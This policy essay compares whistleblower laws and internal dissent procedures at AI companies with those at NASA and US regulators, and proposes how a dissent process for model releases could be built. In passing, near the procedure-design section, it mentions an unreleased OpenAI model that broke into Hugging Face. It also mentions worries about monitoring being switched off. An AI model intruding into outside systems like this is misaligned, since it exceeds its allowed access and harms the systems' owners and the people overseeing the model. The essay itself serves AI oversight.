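The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they reported only to their employer and not to the SEC. A NASA-style dissent is internal and signed, so anyone planning one at an AI company should probably follow AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first.

Employees at other developers may have to find their company's rules for themselves. In December 2025 AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published none of their policies or only fragments, and a month later it still listed those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Someone considering a job offer cannot read an unpublished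 policy, though the policy may still work well.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with power over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

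- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the Act.

The Act also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the person who raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation and give its officers and directors quarterly reports. AIWI thought OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but noted that it did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the required annual notice to staff about their rights. But OpenAI seems to let all its employees use the anonymous channel, while the Act covers a narrower group.

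Large developers must also comply with the safety framework the Act requires them to publish. A company that breaks its own framework may therefore break state law, and an employee who reports the breach does not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. However, a rule that appears only in a voluntary policy may not count. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for this law.

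Someone who only disagrees with a release has to rely on the first ground, which requires a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biologist with good evidence that a model would help people make a weapon could qualify, but the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off almost certainly could not. Even the biologist would be entitled only to updates on the investigation, not to a new decision on the release.

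### European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. An organisation that receives a report through its internal channel must acknowledge it within seven days and, within three months, tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. None of the American rules described here requires as much explanation.

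In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for sending reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Employees can use it without first trying their company's own channel. Going to the media is riskier, because the EU's whistleblower directive protects media disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the danger is imminent.

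An employee who disagrees with a lawful release is not reporting a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee may be able to argue that weak safeguards break the law. To be protected, the employee needs only reasonable grounds for believing this. OpenAI's policy for the EU also protects good-faith reports when it is unclear how the law applies. European employees are therefore legally protected in more disputes about judgement than they would be if the Act contained only precise tests. But the response to a report would still address only whether the developer complied with the law, and a developer might comply while making a decision the employee thought unwise.

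### The federal bill

The United States has no federal law written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Both proposals were still pending in August, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

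The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. That is a lower threshold than California's, which is catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists the remedies, including double back pay, legal costs and the right to go to court instead of private arbitration. The amendment would also cover contractors.

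Federal law already applies this standard to government employees, including NASA's civil servants, which gives them protection that engineers at AI companies lack. But it does not protect a communication about a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals a violation, gross mismanagement or a danger of this kind. A private-sector law built on the same standard would probably also leave many ordinary dissents unprotected.

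Such a law would also leave courts with the hard task of deciding why an employee was fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Better protection for her objections would have helped her only if she could show that they were why she was fired.

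Another proposal could weaken the state laws. Wiblin writes that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If Congress removed California's requirement to publish and follow a framework, an employee could no longer report a breach of the framework as a violation of state law, even if the whistleblower protections survived.

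### NASA's other reporting lines

NASA keeps these functions separate. It set up the NASA Safety Reporting System in 1987, after the Challenger accident, so that people could report hazards confidentially. Reports go to an outside contractor, which removes the sender's identity before passing them to NASA's safety staff. The Inspector General, who is independent of the programmes, investigates fraud, waste, misconduct and mismanagement.

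Neither replaces formal dissent. A dissenter has to help write a joint memo and answer the manager's arguments, which is hardly possible anonymously, but gets a decision and can appeal it. Someone who reports a hazard confidentially gives up the decision and the appeal in return for protection. An engineer who is afraid of their manager may find this worthwhile, but confidential reporting would poorly suit an engineer like Ruiz, who wanted someone senior to decide how many more times to test a valve.

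The other reporting channels do help with retaliation, which NASA's dissent rules forbid without specifying where to complain. Civil servants can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, and employees of NASA's contractors can go to the Inspector General. Both would need to show that the law protects the kind of objection they made, so a dissenter who fears reprisals should identify any danger or broken rule in the memo.

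### A dangerous-capability test cut short

Suppose Haddad, a tester at an AI company, is running a trial to see whether a new model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. Ninety-six volunteers are due to attempt a harmless stand-in task, half of them with the model's help. After 24 volunteers, three of the 12 with the model have succeeded, compared with one of the 12 without it. The release date is close. Her manager decides the difference is too small to matter and ends the trial.

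The results are weak evidence either way. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the group with the model about 30% of the time. But if the same proportions held for all 96 volunteers, with 12 successes in the group with the model and four in the other, that probability would fall to about 3%. The full trial could therefore have found a danger that the short one could not.

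In the first version of the case, the company's framework requires all 96 sessions before release. Haddad needs only the rule and the session log to report a violation, and she does not have to show that the model is dangerous. In the second version, the framework requires "sufficient evidence" and leaves the number of sessions to the manager. The table shows what would happen under each set of rules if her company had adopted it.

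| Channel | All 96 sessions required | Number left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance process | Takes the report. The company must investigate, correct a confirmed breach and inform the board. | Probably finds no breach, though Haddad can ask informally whether there is one. |
| Anthropic's feedback on Risk Reports | Can record the problem but is the slower route. | Takes the objection if a report is in preparation. It reaches the board and the Trust, but nobody owes her a reply. |
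| OpenAI's misconduct process | Takes the report if the manager broke the rule intentionally. She should normally get an update within 30 days. | Does not apply. |
| OpenAI's safety-concern process | Takes the report, whatever the manager intended. | Takes the objection. Compliance checks who decided and what they knew, and tells her when it has finished. |
| SB 53 | Protects her if the rule is in the framework required by the Act. She gets monthly updates if she uses the internal channel. | Protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger. |
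| EU whistleblower rules | Protect her if she reasonably believes that skipping the sessions breached the AI Act. The company owes her feedback with grounds. | Protect her only if she reasonably believes that such limited testing breaches the Act. |
| Formal dissent on NASA's model | Could take the dispute, but a noncompliance report is simpler. | Takes the dispute. A more senior manager decides it in writing, and she can appeal. |

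The second version is hard to cover under laws based on danger because Haddad does not claim to know that the model is dangerous. She thinks the company stopped looking for danger too early. Similarly, the engineers who asked for photographs of Columbia's wing were worried about the foam strike but could not tell how bad the damage was. A law that protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger might not have protected them, because they could not have described such a danger without the photographs.

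OpenAI's process suits her better than the laws do because it covers whether the decision makers had enough information. If they don't know that the trial stopped after 24 volunteers, Compliance can make sure they find out. But if they know and are satisfied, Compliance can close the matter without anyone considering whether 24 was enough.

Haddad may not know whether the framework required the full trial, because frameworks often combine firm requirements with phrases such as "where appropriate". She should then make two separate claims in writing: that the framework required the full trial, and that stopping was a mistake even if it did not. If she makes only the first claim, an investigator could correctly find that the manager broke no rule, and the manager could present that finding as proof that the testing was adequate.

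## Public warning letters from staff

A tester who thinks a trial ended too soon can ask a manager to reopen it, but it is harder to know whom to ask when the worry is that an employer silences its critics or that a whole industry is moving too fast. Some staff have raised such worries in public letters. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees asked the companies for the freedom to criticise them. In July 2025, NASA staff sent the head of the agency a protest letter that they called a formal dissent. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown, and two of their employers backed them.

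### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing his vested shares, which he had already earned. News outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

According to AIWI, since 2017 OpenAI had apparently threatened the shares of people who refused to sign the agreement. Those who signed also promised not to mention it, so the people who knew the terms best could not reveal them.

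On 11 May Kokotajlo described his refusal in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the promise from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take back shares. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

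Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. It began removing them in June and said it would not enforce the old ones.

Within days, publicity changed a practice that had lasted about seven years. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had objected internally before then. The company could also fix this problem alone, without settling any difficult question about the safety of its models.

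### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to give his name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

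The signers argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it. Employees could help to hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

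1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money or shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

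In the fourth principle, the signers conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it before going public. However, none of the four principles would require anyone to rule on a concern, so a company could adopt them all and still leave every objection unanswered.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson pointed to the anonymous Integrity Line, which had opened about two months earlier, and to the new Safety and Security Committee. In its statement, the company did not commit to the four principles. Google did not respond to reporters.

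In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. Five US senators then asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised staff for raising concerns. The commission has not announced any action on the complaint.

Companies have made uneven progress on confidentiality since then. AIWI cites an index that scores companies on whether they have said publicly that their agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means the company has not disclosed such a protection, but it does not prove that the company silences people.

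Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signers for offering so few details. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint: some staff thought Microsoft had not properly tested a new GPT-4 model before adding it to Bing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Such a lack seriously weakens any public letter from AI staff, because the public cannot look at unpublished test results as a manager who hears an internal dissent can. Readers have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen those results.

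### NASA's Voyager Declaration

NASA's formal dissent procedure requires someone to answer staff who use it, and in July 2025 some staff tried to invoke it in public. They published *The NASA Voyager Declaration* with the help of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science. They addressed it to Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, who had also become NASA's interim Administrator 12 days earlier. At first 287 current and former employees signed, 156 of them anonymously, and the total later rose to 363.

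The Trump administration had proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half, and thousands of staff were leaving. The signers objected to seven policies, including staff cuts, the closure of missions that Congress had funded, and withdrawal from international projects. They also opposed any changes to technical authority made for reasons other than safety.

That last objection followed a staff meeting in June. Wattles's *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke ‘rapid and wasteful changes’ at agency* reports that Vanessa Wyche, the acting associate administrator, said at the meeting that NASA was considering how to run programmes more efficiently and how much to spend on oversight. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut who signed the declaration, thought some changes might be welcome because NASA may have become too cautious after Columbia, but he had little confidence that the administration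 would make them properly.

The signers quoted NASA's definition of a formal dissent and wrote, "This document constitutes our Formal Dissent." They said they went straight to Duffy because he was the final step in the chain of technical authority and their concerns affected the whole agency rather than one project.

The first reason is only partly convincing, because a dissent normally reaches the Administrator last. Skipping the lower levels makes more sense when a policy comes from the top, because a project manager cannot reverse an agency-wide staff cut. The signers did not mention asking a Center Director to request an expedited hearing.

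Their second reason is better. The policy they quoted covers "institutional" issues as well as programmes, so they could reasonably argue that an agency-wide decision was open to dissent. In practice, though, a joint memo needs somebody to write the opposing case, and seven policies could have required seven memos with different managers.

| What NASA's procedure requires | What the signers did |
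|---|---|
| A clear request to the decision maker | They told Duffy that the letter was a formal dissent. |
| Reasons why the decision is against NASA's interest | They gave a brief reason for each objection. |
| A joint memo with agreed facts and both positions | They presented only their own side. |
| A decision by the next level of management, followed by any appeals | They went directly to the Administrator. |
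| A dissenter who can approve the memo and receive the decision | More than half of the original signers were anonymous, and some signers no longer worked at NASA. |

Duffy could not have settled every concern the staff raised either, because Congress sets the agency's budget. Scientific American's *NASA Staff Rebuke White House Cuts in Rare Public Dissent* points out that he could in theory have ignored the White House's requests until Congress had finished the budget. Technical authority was more clearly under NASA's control. One named engineer could have filed a dissent about technical authority alone, and the joint memo would then have had to describe the changes NASA was considering, which Wyche's remarks had left vague.

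### What NASA did next

In NASA's published reply, press secretary Bethany Stevens said the agency would "never compromise on safety" and would design staff reductions to protect safety-critical roles. She also attacked the website hosting the letter for promoting "radical, discriminatory" diversity policies. Her statement did not replace the written decision that a formal dissent requires.

It is unclear whether NASA ever handled the declaration as a formal dissent. The CNN and Scientific American reports do not mention a decision by Duffy, but both date from the declaration's release, so they would not include any later reply.

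Some signers may not have expected a response. Ella Kaplan, a contractor who ran a website at Goddard Space Flight Center, told Scientific American that the declaration, which was presented as a formal dissent, was meant to make staff's objections public. She did not expect Duffy to read it.

Others were afraid. In the science magazine Eos, Van Deelen quotes Monica Gorman, an analyst at Goddard who signed by name, as saying that colleagues looked under the bathroom stalls before talking there. NASA's staff could not know how their own leaders would respond. Earlier that month, the Environmental Protection Agency had put about 140 people on leave after its staff signed a similar letter. The director of the National Institutes of Health, whose staff had also written one, said he wanted to foster respectful dissent.

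It is also unclear whether NASA carried out the changes to technical authority that the signers feared. NASA (2026) announced in May that Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, was now also its chief engineer. It said this would help ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". Under the same reorganisation, the mission directorates report to the Administrator, while the center directors still report to Kshatriya, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). Neither source links these changes to the 2025 plans.

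The chief engineer now also serves as associate administrator, NASA's top civil service job. Dissenters benefit because the mission directorates no longer report to that official, which keeps managers and engineers in separate reporting lines up to the Administrator. But the existing dissent rules treat the chief engineer and the associate administrator as successive levels of appeal. Unless NASA changes those rules, an engineer like Ruiz, who lost her case about the valve before the chief engineer, would be appealing to the same person and would have to reach the Administrator to get a fresh hearing.

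### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signers feared that AI systems might soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

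Such tools might include a way to verify that every company was slowing down, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Without one, a company that slowed down would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slowed down alone could lose its position to the others. They also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

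The signers were not rebelling against their employers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety also signed, though thezvi mentions no endorsement from either company.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves a copy of the list from the first day. Of 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, or a little under a quarter. About half the signers of the two earlier letters had withheld their names. It was presumably less frightening to sign by name when one's chief executive had done the same. The remaining anonymous signers may have been worried about something else, such as online abuse.

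An early count quoted by thezvi suggests the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are rough. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy or not yet seen the statement, so these percentages do not measure opinion inside the companies.

The signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down." His colleague Micah Carroll wanted governments to be able to impose even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. All three could sign because they were asking only for the option to slow down.

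Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement was too vague. He argued that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signers. That is probably true, since an open letter, unlike a joint memo, gains signatures by leaving out the points on which people disagree. But the ambiguity also makes the statement harder to act on.

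The day after publication, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. The administration does not appear to have replied to the signers directly, and its later statements were discouraging. On 29 September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything because America was ahead. The channel could build some trust between the two countries, but it would not let anyone verify a slowdown. Also on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

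Some state politicians were more sympathetic. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading companies to work together to pace development. This differed from the request by the companies' staff, who had asked the government to organise it because the companies could not manage it alone.

### Resigning in public

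Some staff warn the public when they resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He later joined Anthropic, where he and Jacob Coxon both signed "Pacing the Frontier". Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

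Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone means what they say, but it does not show that they are right about the technology. People who leave also lose access to new test results and internal channels, and they may not be free to talk. Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality promise he made when he joined OpenAI.

### What a letter can do that a dissent cannot

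A public letter can show that many people share a concern. Under NASA's procedure, one engineer with good reasons should get the same hearing as a hundred. This is fair, but it does not help a manager see how widespread a concern is. Many signatures also make it harder to dismiss the signers as a few unhappy employees.

Publicity can bring in people with power over the organisation. OpenAI's leaders had to answer reporters and senators about the exit agreements, whereas an internal dissent would have gone to executives who, according to Vox, had approved them. People outside the organisation can also sign a public letter, including former employees, who can't file an internal dissent. Most of the named signers of "A Right to Warn" had already left the company they were criticising.

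But a public letter doesn't come with facts that both sides have agreed on. The Voyager signers warned about oversight and Stevens replied with a general assurance about safety, so readers still didn't know what NASA planned to do. It may also be unclear who should decide on a letter. The AI staff appealed in 2026 to "the U.S. government", which could mean the president, Congress or several agencies, and each could leave the reply to another. The NASA staff addressed Duffy by name, and he had a duty to decide formal dissents, but he could still let a press secretary answer the letter.

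### Whether better channels would prevent such letters

Staff may write these letters because nobody inside their organization has to answer their concerns. "A Right to Warn" supports this explanation most directly, since its signers said they would use an adequate internal process first. But the explanation is incomplete even for that letter, because the signers also wanted access to regulators and independent experts. They did not trust the companies to judge themselves, and a duty to reply would not have changed that.

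The Voyager Declaration is a difficult case for this explanation because NASA had a procedure that required managers to answer dissent. The declaration says that employees had already raised concerns with the agency's leaders and still felt pressure to carry out harmful policies. It does not say whether anyone had filed a formal dissent. If nobody had, employees may have been too afraid to use the procedure or thought it pointless, and it could not have kept their complaints private.

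Another explanation is that the letters deal with questions no internal channel could settle. This fits "Pacing the Frontier" very well, because Amodei ran Anthropic and answered only to its board, which could not bind OpenAI or China. It also fits the Voyager signers' objections to the budget, but not their objection to changing technical authority, which the Administrator could have settled. It fits OpenAI's exit agreements worst, because OpenAI could have changed them at any time and did so once the public found out.

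The second explanation therefore fits the largest letter better, while the first better fits complaints about how an organisation treats its own critics. Neither letter from AI staff opposed the release of a particular model, so a procedure for disputes about releases would probably not have prevented either. It could still help with disagreements that never become letters. For example, the testers who thought a GPT-4o update felt slightly off had a small, technical objection, and they would have struggled to collect many signatures for a public letter about it.

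## How a dissent procedure for AI releases could be built

The GPT-4o testers needed an answer to their objection within a few days. To provide such answers, an AI company would have to decide who may object, who rules on the objection, whether the release waits for the ruling, and who can read the record afterwards. NASA's procedure is one model. Other American agencies have run dissent channels for decades, and their mixed results show which designs to avoid.

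### The State Department and the nuclear regulator

In 2020 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed the dissent channels at six federal agencies, including NASA. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* distinguishes reporting channels, which make sure that leaders hear a dissenting view, from resolution channels, which also require the agency to investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. POGO found few public success stories of either kind, but some agencies publish almost nothing about their channels, so there may be successes that outsiders never hear about.

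The State Department's Dissent Channel only lets diplomats report disagreement, and nobody has to investigate what they report. The department set it up in 1971, during the Vietnam War, because leaders were not getting accurate information and leaks were increasing. A diplomat can write directly to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff and normally gets a reply within 60 days, though the reply often just restates existing policy. Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, staff used the channel only five to ten times a year up to 2020.

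The channel has occasionally worked. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes wrote that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hampering American diplomacy. The department's leaders then reassessed their approach, according to the citation for an award he later received. Joseph Cassidy had less success when he challenged the American embassy's political strategy in Iraq. He does not recall a formal reply, but long afterwards he heard that his memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

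The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for resolving dissent. Under the non-concurrence process, which dates from 2006, an employee can object to a draft that is still collecting signatures. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, a procedure the NRC created in 1980 after the Three Mile Island accident. A panel investigates and reports to a senior official, who decides. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and about three differing professional opinions a year.

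Some of these dissents changed what the NRC did. In 2019 an employee who had lost a dispute about reactor fuel appealed, and the agency clarified its policies. Dissenters may also think their agency is too strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes how NRC inspectors cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations in 2017. An NRC employee objected that no requirement covered the issues, and the review panel agreed.

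Many NRC dissenters believed that dissenting had hurt them at work. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of the respondents who had used non-concurrence said it had led to a worse performance rating. These were small groups describing their own cases, so the figures don't prove retaliation, but they would discourage colleagues who were thinking of filing.

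A resolution channel makes more sense for an AI release, because a panel can test whether a filter stops dangerous requests, whereas no panel could have tested whether the embassy's strategy in Iraq was right. Once the panel has established the facts, someone senior still has to judge how much risk to accept.

### Who may file, and against which decisions

A company could accept dissents only from people directly involved in the release. The NRC's non-concurrence process is similarly open only to employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or whose agreement it needs (NRC, 2020). This limits dissents to a small group who know the subject. But the rule might exclude testers who have no formal part in the release review.

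An AI company could accept dissents from any employee or contractor, including people who know little about the model. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) evaluated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) two dissent procedures for the agency. The senior managers Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC should not restrict who could file and should save effort by dealing with minor cases more quickly. An AI company would do well to copy this, because missing a good objection could do much more harm than spending an hour reading a weak one.

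A dissent procedure needs separate provisions for contractors, because AI companies often pay outside specialists to attack their models. The NRC (2023) lets contractors file a differing professional opinion but not appeal, and it can add money to a contract to pay for preparing the opinion. Without such a clause, a contractor would have to object unpaid and against the client's wishes.

The company also has to list the decisions that staff can challenge. A procedure limited to public releases would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because that model was still unreleased.

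| Decision | What someone might object to | When to file |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | The model will get internet access before the monitoring works. | Before the run starts, or before the model gets a new tool |
| Internal use | Staff will let the model change important code without review. | Before anyone outside the test team gets access |
| Public release | The tests were too easy, or the managers are delaying a safe model. | Before the release review ends |
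| Removing a safeguard | The company wants to cut monitoring to save computing power. | Before the change takes effect |

The last row is easy to forget because companies don't hold launch meetings before switching off a monitor. A company could solve this by requiring a named person to approve the removal of any safeguard it relied on when releasing the model.

The NRC's form for a differing professional opinion would need few changes to work for AI releases. The dissenter describes the position they dispute, explains what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

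### Who helps the dissenter, and who pays

A researcher who files alone has to gather evidence, learn the rules and argue with a senior manager on top of her normal job. The NRC lets dissenters do this in paid working time, and a programme manager explains the steps. Someone who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned objection to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate and relay messages. The NRC warns that this may not always protect the person's identity. In an AI team of eight, colleagues would probably guess who had written a detailed criticism of the team's own tests.

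The helper could be a senior member of the safety team, who would understand the problem but might depend on the executive who wants to release the model. Internal audit, the office that checks a company's controls, is more independent because it usually reports to the board, but its staff may not know how to judge a biology experiment. An outside assessor could be both expert and independent, but the dissenter would need permission to talk to it in confidence. "A Right to Warn" also calls for staff to be able to reach independent experts.

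Someone other than the release managers should fund whichever office the company chooses, as with NASA's technical authorities. The board's safety committee could set the budget and salaries of a small dissent office, which could borrow a biologist or a security engineer when needed.

The office would also need someone who is good with people. Harrison traced many of the NRC's problems to weak interpersonal skills and recommended an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps people settle disputes. Three of the four organisations he compared with the NRC had one: NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer.

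### Who decides, and when the board must hear

The official who rules on an NRC non-concurrence normally ranks above the person who will sign the disputed document. This is hard to copy at a company where the chief executive approves releases, because only the board ranks higher. Directors usually work part-time and could not investigate every dispute about a filter.

A panel could investigate the dissent. The NRC's panels normally have three members, including one from a list that the dissenter may provide, and the chair cannot be the dissenter's supervisor. The panel and the dissenter first agree on a summary of the issues. The official who makes the decision does not have to follow the panel's advice, but at the Department of Energy, a decision maker needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendation.

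An AI company could combine the two by letting the chief executive decide after reading the panel's report, but requiring the board's safety committee to hear the dissent if:

- the chief executive wants to overrule the panel
- the company could not undo the decision, as when it publishes a model's weights
- the release would go ahead before anyone has answered the dissent
- the dissenter appeals

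The directors would mainly have to decide whether the company should accept the remaining risk, because the panel will already have dealt with most of the technical questions. This should partly answer executives who object to directors settling such questions. For other dissents, the company could follow the NRC's internal rule that papers going to its commissioners should include any significant differing opinions. Adding a paragraph to the board's papers would take almost no effort.

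### Whether the release waits

While a dissent is under review, the company can hold the release or proceed at risk. NASA lets managers proceed at risk. When someone files a non-concurrence at the NRC, an official normally signs the disputed document only after the agency has finished evaluating the objection. In rare cases the official may sign earlier, after coordinating with the director of the office that runs the procedure. The NRC also says nobody should hold the dissenter accountable for the delay.

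A hold gives managers a reason to answer quickly. It also lets one employee delay a product, and someone could misuse that power. Proceeding at risk avoids that problem, but after a release the company has customers, publicity and revenue to protect, so changing course is harder.

What the company should do while the panel reviews a dissent depends on what it could later undo. It should always wait for the panel's decision before publishing weights. If the model runs on the company's own computers, a limited release might be acceptable during the review. If the dispute is about removing a safeguard, the company can leave it on, which usually causes little disruption. Training could continue without the new tool or permission that caused the dispute.

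A hold on a release should have an end date so that a slow panel can't delay the release indefinitely. Someone other than the release manager should have to approve lifting the hold early and give written reasons.

### How much time to allow

Dissent procedures have usually been far too slow for a software release. Most differing professional opinions at the NRC between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. At NASA, two dissents that a safety manager helped with took four to seven months.

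In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets, under pressure from Congress and the White House to speed up its work. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the figures:

| Procedure | Earlier figure | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days, the time cases had taken | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days, a target the NRC did not always meet | 11–21 business days |

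The NRC now ranks each case by its importance to safety and checks whether it has already answered the same objection. Reviewers work on the case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal duties. In two trials with non-concurrences, the agency answered in an average of 7.5 business days, which suggests that a careful organisation can answer a technical dissent in under two weeks. However, the evidence is only two cases, described by the official in charge of the agency's staff, so it is not enough to establish that the faster answers are as good.

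Dissenters may care less about speed than managers do. Harrison found that people who filed at the NRC mostly worried about whether the procedure worked, while the officials deciding their cases worried about how much effort it took. In 2013, 89% of the respondents who had filed a differing professional opinion said the panel's review was timely, even though most cases had taken much longer than the target. But those dissenters were often disputing policies that would last for years, whereas an AI tester gains little from an excellent answer that comes three months after the release. A company that allows releases to proceed at risk therefore needs an even shorter deadline than one that holds them.

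### Who may read the record

While a differing professional opinion is open, the NRC limits access to its records to people who need them. When the case closes, the agency lists it on an internal website so employees can learn the outcome. The dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name, and managers decide what to release. The file for NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), for example, includes a senior official's response to the dissenter's appeal.

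The State Department is much more secretive. In the 1970s the diplomat Thomas Boyatt used the Dissent Channel to criticise American policy before the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. When a congressional committee demanded his memo, the department handed over a text that mixed it with other material. It took more than 30 years and a lawsuit to get the original published.

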